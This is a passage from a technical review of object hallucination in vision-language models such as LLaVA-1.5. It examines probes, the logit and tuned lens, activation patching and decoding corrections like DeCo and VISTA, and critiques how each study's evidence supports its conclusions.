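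| Method | What it changes | Extra runs of the model | CHAIR per caption, greedy search | POPE F1 on COCO images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | scores and hidden states | one over the prompt, without the image | 46.4 → 20.4 | 85.6 → 86.3 |
| LISA | attention scores, and so hidden states; final scores | none | 45.0 → 34.2 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| DAMO | hidden states after the trigger | none | not reported | 86.1 → 86.4 |
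| DCLA | hidden states of drifting layers | none | not reported | 86.1 → 86.5 |

All the figures are for LLaVA-1.5, and the POPE scores are averages over the three kinds of question. As with the layer-contrast methods, the corrected POPE scores are close together, and the size of each gain depends mostly on the baseline.

Unlike VCD, none of the four methods needs a second run of the model for every token. Tang and colleagues measured 138 milliseconds per question for both DAMO and DCLA, compared with 112 for ordinary decoding and 372 for VCD. VISTA produced 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 35.0 for ordinary decoding.

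Unlike the corrections in DAMO and DCLA, VISTA's steering vector uses a comparison with a run that had no image. DAMO and DCLA use only the model's own earlier layers, so they can preserve visual evidence only if those layers contain it.

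## Do intermediate layers hold the right answer, and when does the wrong one form?

DeCo and several later methods assume that an intermediate layer holds a better answer than the one the model outputs. The experiments behind this assumption test different things. Suppose a model is about to write "fork" for the photograph of broccoli. The claim that layer 20 holds the right answer could mean any of the following:

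- A trained classifier can tell from the hidden state at layer 20 that the photograph shows no fork.
- The logit lens at layer 20 ranks "carrot" above "fork".
- The model would have written "carrot" if it had relied more on what layer 20 contains.

One of these can be true without the others. If a classifier succeeds by combining parts of the hidden state that the output head ignores, the lens would still rank "fork" first. The lens can also rank "carrot" first because carrots are common in photographs of food, regardless of what this photograph shows.

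DeCo used probes to test whether a classifier can recover the presence of an object, and a layer-by-layer study of captions to test how the layers rank candidate words. Its lower hallucination rates show that a rule applied after the last layer can benefit from an intermediate layer's ranking, but they don't show that the model's own later layers could have used the same evidence. Testing that requires a change inside the model.

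### What a probe can recover, and how early

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images, half of them about absent objects. At every layer, they trained two probes on the hidden state at the last position of the question to measure how early in the network the relevant facts could be recovered. One probe predicted whether the object was in the image. The other used only the questions about absent objects and predicted whether the model would wrongly answer "Yes".

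Bendre and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The presence probe reached 0.958 at layer 8, and the hallucination probe reached 0.970 at layer 12. They conclude that the model's answer becomes fixed in the middle of the network, long before the last layers.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. The second probe shows that by layer 12 the hidden state contains enough to predict the error, but not that "Yes" already outranks "No" there. The state might combine weak visual evidence with a strong association between plates and forks, which later layers might turn into a "Yes". A probe trained on the outcomes would learn to predict the error from that combination. DeCo's account of the late layers could then still be right, but the result makes it unlikely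 that those layers produce the error without any basis in the earlier ones.

The presence probe could score 0.958 overall and still fail on the questions where the model wrongly answered "Yes", because these made up only about 260 of the 4,500 questions about absent objects. The researchers also ranked just the questions that the model had answered "Yes", 3,453 of them correctly, by the probe's estimate that the object was present. A wrong "Yes" had a lower estimate than a correct one in 88% to 89% of pairs. So the probe often detects that an object is absent even when the model says it is present, which agrees with the results from DeCo's probes on AMBER.

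We would need to run the same calculation on the model's final scores to show that the probe recovers something the last layer has lost, because a wrong "Yes" may have scored only slightly higher than "No" at the output.

The scores may also be somewhat inflated. POPE's COCO questions cover 500 images, with 18 questions each, and unless the researchers kept each image's questions together, the same image could appear in both the training and test data. The probe also doesn't depend entirely on a clear view, since a presence probe at the last layer still reached 0.777 when the researchers covered the images with noise, as VCD does. Traces of the picture probably survive the noise, but the object's name may also help the probe if some objects are present more often than others when POPE asks about them.

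A probe can learn a lot from the questions alone. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on the last layer's logits for the first token of an answer. One task was to recognise questions that contradict the picture, such as "What are the three cats doing?" when there are two cats. A classifier that received only CLIP's encoding of the question was right 84.8% of the time, even though the task should require seeing the picture. The classifier trained on LLaVA's logits was right 92.4% of the time. The researchers concluded that the datasets were biased, so that the wording often gave the answer away.

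Zhao and colleagues also tested their method on POPE. When trained on questions about 1,000 other COCO images, the classifier raised LLaVA's accuracy from 87.0% to 90.2% on random questions, from 85.9% to 89.9% on popular ones and from 83.7% to 85.3% on adversarial ones. When trained on only 100 images, it lowered accuracy on the adversarial questions to 82.8%.

This result complicates the idea that the last layers erase the evidence. The classifier's input was the last layer's output, which for LLaVA is 32,000 scores (logits). These still contained information about the image that the model did not use when choosing between "Yes" and "No". On tasks such as recognising unanswerable questions, the hidden states of the middle layers did as well as the final logits or better, and those of the last few layers did slightly worse. So some information seems to fade, but much of it remains in the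 final output.

### Which layers rank the right answer first

A correction that adds a layer's scores needs the output head to score the right word highly at that layer. It isn't enough that a classifier can recover the fact there. *When Looking Is Not Enough*, whose LaSCD method selects layers by how jagged their attention to the image is, tested this on questions the model got wrong in MME's four hallucination subtasks. The least jagged layer gave the correct answer in 43% of these cases, compared with 7.7% for the layer with the most attention to the image.

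In one case, LLaVA-1.5 is asked whether a cricket bat is under the batter's body. It isn't, but the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.58. The logit lens shows "Yes" overtaking "No" in the intermediate layers and leading by a wide margin well before the output. "No" regains the lead at one deep layer, the least jagged, and then loses it again. Attention to the image is highest at the layer that produces the wrong answer.

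Neither the 43% nor the 7.7% shows that a layer holds better information. The questions have two possible answers, and the researchers selected only questions the model got wrong, so any layer that disagrees with the output is right. A layer whose scores favoured "Yes" or "No" at random would be right half the time, more often than the least jagged layer's 43%. The layer with the most attention to the image is right only 7.7% of the time because it almost always agrees with the output, which would be natural if it is near the end of the network.

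The missing number is how often the same layer disagrees with the output when the output is right. Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its least jagged layer contradicts 43% of the 150 wrong answers. Switching to that layer would correct about 65 answers. If the layer also contradicted 43% of the correct answers, switching would spoil about 365. For switching to correct more answers than it spoils, the layer would have to contradict fewer than about 7.6% of the correct ones. Adding a fraction of the layer's scores to the final scores changes an answer only when the final scores are close, but it can still spoil correct answers as well as fix wrong ones.

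LaSCD's default settings don't depend on the 43%, since they never add the least jagged layer.

Wu and colleagues avoid this selection problem because they measured each layer's performance on POPE without restricting the test to errors. For LLaVA-1.5, the hallucination rate peaks at 60.87% in the shallow layers and then mostly falls until the output. For LLaVA-NeXT, it peaks at 44.44% in the shallow layers, falls, and rises again in the deeper ones. Object recognition accuracy was highest at layer 25 for LLaVA-1.5 and layer 17 for LLaVA-NeXT, and by the last layer it had dropped by 4.45% and 11.12%, respectively.

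If late layers typically replaced correct objects with invented ones, the hallucination rate should rise towards the output layer. It does in LLaVA-NeXT but mostly doesn't in LLaVA-1.5, the source of most of DeCo's evidence.

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy drops in the last layers, but its hallucination doesn't increase. This could happen if those layers moved answers towards "No", because the model would then affirm fewer absent objects but also deny more objects that are there. The counts from Bendre and colleagues are consistent with this. LLaVA-1.5 denied 1,047 of the 4,500 present objects and affirmed only about 260 of the absent ones, so four in five of its errors on POPE were denials. Some of the answers that its intermediate layers get right on POPE may therefore be about present objects that the model fails to confirm, which isn't hallucination.

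Wu and colleagues also found that attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5 peaks at layer 25, where recognition accuracy also peaks. They take this to mean that high attention marks the layer with the best view of the image. LaSCD's 7.7% seems to contradict this. The two results can be partly reconciled, because a layer can be accurate overall and still share most of the output's errors. But if layer 25 is 4.45 points more accurate than the last layer, and the last layer has the 81.4% accuracy that Wu and colleagues report for greedy search, then layer 25 must be right on at least 24% of the questions the last layer gets wrong, about three times LaSCD's figure. The tests differ, since MME includes counting and position, and the layer with the most attention varies from question to question. Nobody has run both measurements on the same questions.

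### What DeCo's selection of cases leaves open

DeCo's study of 500 COCO captions has an advantage over the yes/no tests because the next word in a caption could be any of thousands, so a layer that disagrees with a wrong output isn't automatically right. But its results also depend on which cases were selected.

DeCo's analysis started from objects that the model had wrongly mentioned, so the wrong word must almost always have ended up with a high score. If the scores of two plausible words fluctuate from layer to layer, searching backwards from these cases will sometimes find a layer where the right word was ahead. The same search on correctly named objects would sometimes find a layer where a wrong word was ahead. The search covered nine layers, 20 to 28. If the right word had an independent 5% chance of leading at each layer, it would lead at one or more of them in 37% of cases. Neighbouring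 layers are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller, but measuring it requires checking the correctly named objects too.

DeCo also kept only near misses, in which a correct word was still a candidate at the last layer. Its results are good evidence that when the right word narrowly loses, it has often been ahead somewhere between layers 20 and 28, but they give no estimate of how many hallucinations are near misses.

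The layers DeCo uses and the early timing that Bendre and colleagues found don't necessarily conflict either. A POPE question names the object, so the model can start comparing the name with the image as soon as it processes the question. When writing a caption, the model first has to choose which object to mention. An error that a probe can predict at layer 12 on a yes/no question may well not form until layer 25 in a caption.

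### When the logit lens gives no usable reading

All the rankings above rely on the logit lens, which doesn't work on some newer models. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) studies three model families in two sizes each and uses the lens to trace information through their layers. It leaves Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B out of this analysis because the lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for them. The lens did work for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-2B and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, so it can work on one model and fail on a larger one in the same family.

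If the lens produces noise at layers 20 to 28, so does any formula that adds or subtracts the lens's scores at those layers, which is a practical problem for DeCo and similar methods.

Even where the lens works, it can distort readings of the last few layers. Xiu and colleagues estimated how much a model's prediction depended on the text alone and on the combination of text and image. In most of the models they traced, the text's contribution peaked at the second-to-last layer and then dropped sharply, while the combination's contribution jumped at the last layer. The last layer may really merge the two sources, but it is also the only layer whose state the output head was trained to read, so part of the jump could come from the measurement. The same doubt applies to the sharp fall of "umbrella" from about layer 30 in DeCo's example.

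Scores at different layers are also on different scales. For questions where LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, Bendre and colleagues compared the lead of "Yes" over "No" with the clear image and with VCD's distorted one. At layer 19, the lead was on average 17.88 logits larger with the clear image. Later layers cancelled most of this difference, leaving 3.32 at the last layer, where the typical lead was 3.16. A gap of 2 logits at an intermediate layer therefore needn't mean the same as a gap of 2 at the output, though DeCo's formula adds the two together.

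Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It adds a small trained correction before the output head reads the state:

$$p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\phi(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. Training adjusts them to minimize the KL divergence between $p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell$ and the model's final prediction, while the model stays fixed. If layer 20 represents "umbrella" in a different direction from the one the output head uses, the ordinary lens would miss the word, but the correction can learn to map the first direction to the second.

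The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, including its mistakes, so it is biased towards hallucinated words. When the model writes "bird" instead of "umbrella", a well-trained tuned lens should favour "bird" as early as the state allows. If it still ranks "umbrella" first at layer 24, this is stronger evidence than the same result from the ordinary lens. If it ranks "bird" first, "umbrella" could still be recoverable from the state. Training the lens's correction on the true objects would remove this bias, but it would turn the lens into a probe, with a probe's weaknesses.

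### Whether the model could have used the evidence

Two studies from the second half of 2026 looked at the image-token positions instead of the last position, and each changed the model's input or attention to see how this affected the output.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) investigated what share of errors occurs even though the model has encoded the evidence for the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 labelled photographs, with questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" In these models the image tokens come before the question, and a token can attend only to earlier positions, so the states at the image positions don't depend on the question.

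Their probe, VELens, applies the logit lens to the image tokens inside the object's labelled box. For a red light, it computes the share of competing colour words that rank below "red" at each layer, then feeds these scores to a small classifier. A second probe checks that the model has located the object. Together, the probes reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. The lens is therefore somewhat useful even on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where Xiu and colleagues could not get meaningful predictions from it. The two studies apply the lens at different positions, and VELens needs only the order of a few competing words, which can be informative even when the top-ranked word is nonsense.

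For LLaVA, the probes found the evidence in 84.4% of the wrong answers, and for Qwen in 70.0%. Since a probe can find evidence that isn't there, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Write $M = 1$ if the probes find evidence for the right answer and $M = 0$ if they don't, and let $X_-$ be the same image with noise over the object. Then among the model's errors

$$\text{share with evidence} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{P(M(X) = 0)}{P(M(X_-) = 0)}.$$

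For LLaVA, the probes found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. Some of the other errors may also lack evidence, because the probes can find evidence where there is none. On the noisy images, they correctly found no evidence about 69% of the time, a rate inferred from the published bound. At most 15.6 / 0.69, or about 22.5%, of errors therefore lack evidence, and at least 77.5% have it. For Qwen, at least 61.0% of errors have evidence.

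The bound assumes that the probes are at least as likely to indicate missing evidence when the evidence is truly missing as when noise partly hides the object. This assumption could fail for objects with a typical colour, because a state that encodes "banana" may rank "yellow" above other colours even if the model has encoded nothing about this banana's colour.

Veikherman and colleagues came closest to testing whether the model can use this evidence when they increased the attention from every text token to the image tokens inside the object's box, at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others, so encoded evidence does make an error easier to correct. But three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, even though the boost targeted the right part of the image. The test also covered only errors, and the same boost could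 spoil answers that were right.

These results support DeCo's claim that models often encode evidence that their answers contradict, but not its account of where to find that evidence. Evidence at the image positions may never reach the last position, which is the one DeCo reads, in which case no intermediate layer's next-word scores will contain it. Veikherman and colleagues also found no single depth at which the evidence appears. In Qwen, evidence about material was already strong in the early layers, while evidence about colour and the object itself rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA, evidence about the object increased more gradually. A fixed range such as layers 20 to 28 is therefore unlikely to suit every model and every kind of question. The study also didn't include questions about whether an object was present, so its percentages may not carry over to object hallucination.

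In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and compared its attention for real and invented objects. In layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image is strongest, the model attended to the image about equally for both, but the patches it attended to differed. For a real suitcase, the logit lens on those patches gave fragments such as "suit" and "lug". For an invented mobile phone, the model attended to a blurry patch on the ground, and the lens output didn't indicate a phone.

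The researchers then masked the image patches that received the most attention and generated the description again. If the invented object disappeared, they attributed it to visual uncertainty, as when a round, ceramic-looking area leads the model to write "bowl". If it remained and the attention moved elsewhere, they attributed it to the context, as when a kitchen leads the model to mention a microwave. Visual errors were about twice as common as contextual ones.

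DeCo's explanation fits contextual errors well. In those cases, the lens on the attended patches often gave objects that were in the picture, but the model still wrote the invented one. The explanation fits visual errors badly, because the patches themselves are ambiguous and an intermediate layer may not contain a better word. If the split is right, restoring suppressed evidence addresses about a third of the invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions. DeCo's analysis covered only near misses, so it may have left out many of the visual errors.

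This seems to contradict DeCo's finding that in 91% of cases the invented word is still a candidate without the image, but both can be true. The text may make "bowl" one of several plausible words, and the blurry round patch may then lead the model to choose it.

The split is rough, though. Masking a patch can also remove context, such as part of a table that made "bowl" likely, and a regenerated description can leave out an object because it covers different things. Masking patches of the same size elsewhere in the image would show how often an invented object disappears for these reasons alone.

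### An experiment that would decide the question

The existing studies leave out either the correct answers, the cases without a good alternative, or the model's own use of the evidence. One experiment could include all three. It would use captions and run on LLaVA-1.5 and at least one newer model for which the ordinary lens fails.

Whenever the model is about to name an object, the researchers would use a tuned lens to record the next-word scores at each layer. They would keep the steps that produce a real object as well as those that produce an invented one, and would count errors with no correct word among the candidates as cases that no layer can repair. The researchers would have to fix the rule for choosing the layer beforehand, on other images, so that searching for the best of nine layers doesn't inflate the result.

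Whether switching to an intermediate layer's answer reduces errors depends on how often that layer ranks a correct object first when the output is an invented one, and how often it ranks an absent object first when the output is correct. In the DeCo paper's tests, 14.7% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 named were invented, or 147 out of every 1,000. If the chosen layer ranked a correct object first in 40% of those cases, switching to it would fix about 59 errors. To avoid causing more errors than that, it would have to rank an absent object first in fewer than 7% of the 853 cases where the named object was real.

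A second part would test whether the model's later layers can use the information that a presence probe detects. While the model answers a POPE question, researchers could shift the hidden state, at layer 12 for instance, towards "absent" along the direction the probe relies on. A positive result would be that this shift turns wrong "Yes" answers into "No" much more often than a shift of the same size in a random direction, and leaves correct "Yes" answers mostly unchanged.

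DeCo's account predicts that the first rate is high and the second is low in the layers just before the last one. If the two rates were similar, DeCo's gains would need another explanation. If the shift worked but the tuned lens rarely ranked the right word first, the evidence would be inside the model but not in its next-word scores, and a correction would have to change the hidden states instead of adding up logits.

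## Why visual evidence fades with depth

Researchers use "fading" for three different observations. First, every layer revises the vectors of the image tokens, and a detail such as the outline of an umbrella may be easier to recover from those vectors halfway through the network than at the end. Second, the hidden state at the last position predicts the next word, and in DeCo's example "umbrella" loses its lead to "bird" there within a single step of generation. Third, in the experiments behind VISTA, words for objects actually in the picture sank in the model's rankings as a description got longer.

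Visual evidence can fade at the image positions and at the text positions independently. In LLaVA-style models, the vectors at the image positions don't depend on the text that follows, so they stay the same however much the model writes. If word 200 of a caption is less faithful than word 20, the cause must be at the text positions. The word "umbrella" can also lose its lead over other words at the last position while the image tokens still encode an umbrella.

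### The language prior takes over

DeCo argues that the last few layers raise the probability of words that the text makes likely. Its main evidence, the 91% overlap between the candidate words with and without the image, comes only from the last layer's output. This overlap shows that the text makes the wrong word plausible, but not which layers add that preference.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for those layers with activation patching. This technique copies part of the model's computation from one run into another and measures how the answer changes. They used five models (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, and InternVL3 in two sizes) and 1,000 of POPE's adversarial questions for each. Every question went through three kinds of run:

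1. In the clean run, the model receives the image and the question as usual.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives the same input with heavy random noise on all the image tokens. Accuracy falls to about 50%, which is chance.
3. In a patched run, the researchers repeat the corrupted run but give one component the output it had in the clean run. A component is the attention or the feed-forward network of one layer.

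With $\Delta$ for the lead of the correct answer over the wrong one, in logits, the effect of a component is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose the correct answer trails by 0.5 in the corrupted run, and restoring the feed-forward network of layer 20 puts it ahead by 0.7. The effect is then 1.2, so that network evidently carries some of the image information the answer depends on.

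Liu, Zhong and colleagues then compared each component's effect on questions the model answered correctly with its effect on questions where it hallucinated. They call the components with a clearly larger effect on correct answers the grounding pathway (18 components in LLaVA-1.6) and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers the hallucination pathway (30 components).

The grounding components lie mostly in the middle and later layers. The hallucination components cluster in the early and final layers, which only partly matches DeCo's account. In Qwen3-VL, the three strongest hallucination components are all in the last four layers, which fits that account. In LLaVA-1.6, the strongest is in layer 7, and in the larger InternVL3, the three strongest are in layers 2, 4 and 15 of 48.

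The grounding components, which normally carry visual evidence, pushed the model towards the error when it hallucinated. In LLaVA-1.6 their average effect was +0.51 on correct answers and −0.31 on hallucinated ones, and the same reversal appeared in all five models. Liu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that the language prior had redirected what these components encode.

The result does not fully support that conclusion. When a model hallucinates, its clean run favours the wrong answer, so restoring any component that carries much of the clean run's information will tend to lower $\Delta$. Some reversal therefore follows from the measure itself. Both runs also contain the same question, so any bias from the text is present in both. If the text alone caused the error, restoring a component's response to the image should not have strengthened it. Something in the picture probably supported the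 wrong answer, either a shape that resembles the object or a scene where the object is common, as is typical of POPE's adversarial questions. The noise may also contribute, if it makes a model default to "no" and restoring any component brings back some of its "yes" answers.

The researchers also scaled down the outputs of the hallucination components. The share of absent objects that the models said were present fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two points. For LLaVA-1.6, they scaled down only the ten strongest components, because scaling down all 30 lowered accuracy by nine points. Scaling down the same number of random components in three models raised the share by 3 points on average, so the reduction depended on which components they scaled down.

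But scaling down the hallucination pathway mostly turned "yes" answers into "no", whether or not the object was present. Llama 3.2 Vision affirmed 18.4% of absent objects before the change and 4.4% after it, yet its accuracy fell slightly, from 84.8% to 84.6%. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so the share of those that the model denied must have risen from about 12% to about 26%. The same arithmetic gives a rise from 15% to 22% for Qwen3-VL and from 8% to 22% for the smaller InternVL3.

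A general shift towards "no" doesn't explain all of the results, though. On AMBER, the same intervention reduced false confirmations of relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three models, but barely changed false confirmations of attributes such as colour in three of the five. Such a shift should have reduced both. Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that attribute errors come more from imprecise vision than from the language prior.

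The logit lens check also casts doubt on the name "hallucination pathway". In Qwen3-VL, each layer in this pathway lowered the correct answer's lead by an average of 0.68 when the model was right and raised it by an average of 0.46 when the model was wrong. Four of the five models showed the same pattern. These layers pushed against whichever answer the model finally gave, so they seem more likely to reduce its confidence than to introduce false objects.

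### The evidence moves into the text tokens

Visual evidence could also disappear from the image tokens because other tokens have taken it over. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure this with partial information decomposition, a way of dividing up what two sources tell us about a third quantity. Here the sources are the average hidden state of the image tokens, $X_V$, and the average hidden state of the question tokens, $X_L$, both at the same layer. The third quantity, $Y$, is the answer. The total information splits into four parts:

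$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S.$$

Redundant information, $R$, is available from either source alone. Unique information is available from only one source: $U_V$ from the image tokens and $U_L$ from the question tokens. Synergistic information, $S$, is available only when the two are combined. For example, if $Y$ is whether two tossed coins match, seeing one coin gives no information about $Y$, but seeing both determines it.

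When a model is asked "What colour is the traffic light?", at first only the image tokens encode "red", so the colour counts towards $U_V$. Once attention copies the colour to the question tokens, it is redundant, because both sets of tokens encode it. $U_V$ can therefore fall without any evidence being lost. If the image tokens then stop encoding the colour, it becomes unique to the question tokens.

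Wu, Zhang and Zhou applied this to LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six kinds of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs. In LLaVA-1.5, the vision-only part peaked at layer 0 or 1 and then declined. The language-only part changed little until about layer 19 and then rose steeply. By the final layer, the language-only part made up about 82% of the total, compared with 6% for the vision-only part.

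Calling this quantity "language-only" is misleading because the question tokens attend to the image, so their hidden states can contain visual content. The late rise is therefore not evidence that the language prior has taken over. Part of the rise also follows from the order of the input, because the model can only combine image and question at the question tokens or later.

The total averages 22 bits, enough to pick out one of about four million equally likely answers, and Wu, Zhang and Zhou warn against reading the absolute values literally. They also report that synergy is below 2% of the total, but their table for LLaVA-1.5 shows an average of about 6%, and more than 2% on each of the six tasks.

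Their causal test is harder to reconcile with the explanation. In LLaVA-1.6, they blocked the question tokens from attending to the image tokens at all 32 layers. They predicted that more information would stay in the image tokens, and for questions about relations it did, with $U_V$ rising from 0.72 to 0.85 bits. But the language-only part also rose, from 21.48 to 23.14 bits. It rose in three of the six tasks and fell by no more than 3.3% in the others. If it consisted mainly of visual evidence copied into the question tokens, blocking the copying should have reduced it sharply. Wu, Zhang and Zhou attribute the rise to compensation in later layers. It seems at least as likely that most of the language-only part never came from the image.

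Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, provide more direct evidence for the movement. They also used patching, but with two real images in place of an image and noise. Both images go with the same question and have different answers, for instance a circle and a square with the question "What is the shape of the object in the image?" While the model processes the circle, the researchers replace the hidden states of one group of tokens with those from the run on the square. If the answer changes to "square", the model was relying on those tokens. With $p$ for the probability of "square" in each of the three runs (the circle, the circle after patching, and the square), they score the effect as

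$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{circle}}}{p_{\text{square}} - p_{\text{circle}}}.$$

Suppose the model gives "square" a probability of 0.02 for the circle image, 0.92 for the square image, and 0.65 for the circle image after patching. The score is then (0.65 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.70.

They first replaced the question tokens' states at every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, so that the question tokens indicated one answer and the image tokens another. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the question tokens indicated.

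| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where one object is in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

For objects, the answer almost always followed the image tokens. Patching one layer at a time also showed that the image tokens had a strong effect throughout the network, while the question tokens had none at any layer. The last position picked up the object's identity directly from the image tokens in the later layers. For relations, the information passed into the question tokens in the middle layers, after which the image tokens no longer affected the answer. Measuring only the image tokens' influence would therefore suggest that the visual evidence had faded, although the model still answered correctly.

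The route from image to answer can change. When the researchers listed the possible answers in the prompt, object naming began to depend on the question tokens as well. When they blocked the last position from attending to the image, accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +3.6 points, because the model could still use the copy of the visual information in the question tokens. They also replaced the photograph with noise and inserted the question tokens' states from a run with the real photograph, and the model still chose the right object from a fixed list 82% of the time.

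LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model used in most of the correction methods, is a partial exception. Its patching results followed the same broad pattern, but blocking its question tokens from attending to the image lowered its accuracy at naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image. The same block did not lower Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy. Blocking LLaVA-1.5's last position from attending to the image lowered its accuracy by only half a point. The direct route may therefore be less able to work on its own in LLaVA-1.5 than in newer models.

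This matters for methods tuned on objects. DeCo's range of layers 20 to 28 is based on errors in naming objects. If the last position receives an object's identity directly from the image tokens in the later layers, that would help explain why the right name is often ahead there. The evidence for a word like "left" takes another route, so the word may not lead in the same layers. This could be one reason DeCo improved the existence scores of all four models on MME but lowered the position scores of two. As Salazar and colleagues point out, methods that increase the last position's attention to the image strengthen only the direct route from the image tokens. DAID adds the layer with the most attention to the image, so it probably has a similar weakness with relations.

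POPE's questions fall somewhere between the tasks in the table because they ask about an object but also name it. Salazar and colleagues didn't test questions of that kind. They also used only image pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images, with single-word answers. Their results describe how evidence moves through the model when the model answers correctly, but don't show whether that evidence is lost when the model hallucinates.

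### Late layers turn to producing text

A third explanation is that late layers serve a different function. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied the image tokens' value vectors in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. In attention, each token has a key, which affects how much other tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the content they receive. The model computes an image token's values once and stores them for reuse.

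The researchers tested whether these vectors alone were good enough for six visual tasks. Some tasks involve segmentation, which means marking the parts of an image that belong to an object. For one of these, they compared each image value with a vector for the object's name and marked the patches that matched best. Other tasks involve correspondence, such as finding the same point on two different animals of one species.

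In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, segmentation improved gradually up to layers 14 and 15, then dropped steeply. Correspondence improved at layers 7 to 10, then declined steadily. The language model first adds to the visual information it receives. In one correspondence test, its best values matched 46.1% of points correctly, compared with 36.9% for the image tokens at the input. The other two models in the study showed a similar rise and fall.

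Liu, Kamath and colleagues suggest that the drop likely happens because later layers start to focus on generating text. This explanation needs some adjustment, since the model doesn't generate text at the image positions, but it fits how these models are trained. Training rewards only the predicted words, so once the text tokens have drawn the relevant information from the image tokens, nothing in training pushes the later layers to preserve an object's outline. No later computation uses the last layer's output at the image positions. On this reading, the drop is mostly harmless.

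It also doesn't contradict the finding that object identity stays available in the image tokens throughout Qwen3-VL-4B, because marking the edges of an umbrella takes much finer information than knowing that there is one. But some useful evidence goes unused. On the art-style questions of BLINK, a test of visual perception, Liu, Kamath and colleagues found that the language model had the correct information but didn't use it in its answer in 33.3% of cases.

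At the last position, producing text has a more direct effect, because the model needs a word that fits the sentence. Suppose a caption so far reads "A man sits on a red motorcycle" and the next word should be "and". An intermediate layer may still rank "motorcycle" first, while the last layer ranks "and" first. The logit lens would show an object word dropping from first place in the final layers, just as "umbrella" did, but here there is no hallucination because "and" is correct. The early excitation in VISTA's rankings probably reflects the same tendency. A strong correction would return "motorcycle" to first place and make the caption repeat it, which may be why DeCo repeats words when $\alpha$ is too high.

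DeCo's own study of captions avoids this confusion, because it looked only at steps where the model had named an object.

Late suppression also occurs in text-only models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to count letters, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than chance.

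Linear probes could still recover the count from the hidden state at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy at most layers, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. At the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, accuracy was under 80%. Some of the information had failed to reach that position even before the final layers. Similarly, some of the evidence in the image tokens never reaches the position DeCo reads.

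The final layers then lowered the probability of the correct count. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to almost every question. On about 100 wrong answers, the logit lens indicated that attention in its last layer lowered the correct count's probability by about 9 points, and the feed-forward networks in its last two layers lowered it by another 12. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last feed-forward network accounted for almost all of the effect, at about 7.5 points. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions behaved similarly.

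Datta and colleagues' measure, the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one, overstates suppression to some extent. If the wrong answer "1" leads the correct answer "2" by 0.2 logits and no other answer matters, the gap is 0.10. If the last layer only multiplies the logits by five, the gap grows to 0.46, although the correct answer was never ahead. And since the researchers selected cases the model got wrong, the final gap had to favour the wrong count. Their patching results are independent evidence of suppression, because restoring one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer reduced the correct answer's lead.

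Late suppression of a correct answer is therefore not specific to vision, and the decay of image tokens alone can't fully explain it. The habit of answering "1" is a kind of prior, so the study is compatible with DeCo's account. It also suggests a broader version of that account, in which the last layers favour a safe default answer whether the evidence against it comes from a picture or from the spelling of a word.

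### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these processes can happen in the same model, because they act at different positions. Evidence about a spatial relation can pass to the question tokens in the middle layers, after which the image tokens can lose detail without harm. The last layers can still bias the final prediction towards common words. The explanations conflict only over why the model produces a particular wrong word.

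If the language prior causes the fading, the right word should lose its lead mainly at steps where the model hallucinates, and the wrong word should rise in the same late layers when the model is given no image. If the last layers are mostly arranging the sentence, object words should fall just as much in accurate captions, especially where the next word is "and" or "the". Comparing correct and invented objects layer by layer would distinguish these two explanations.

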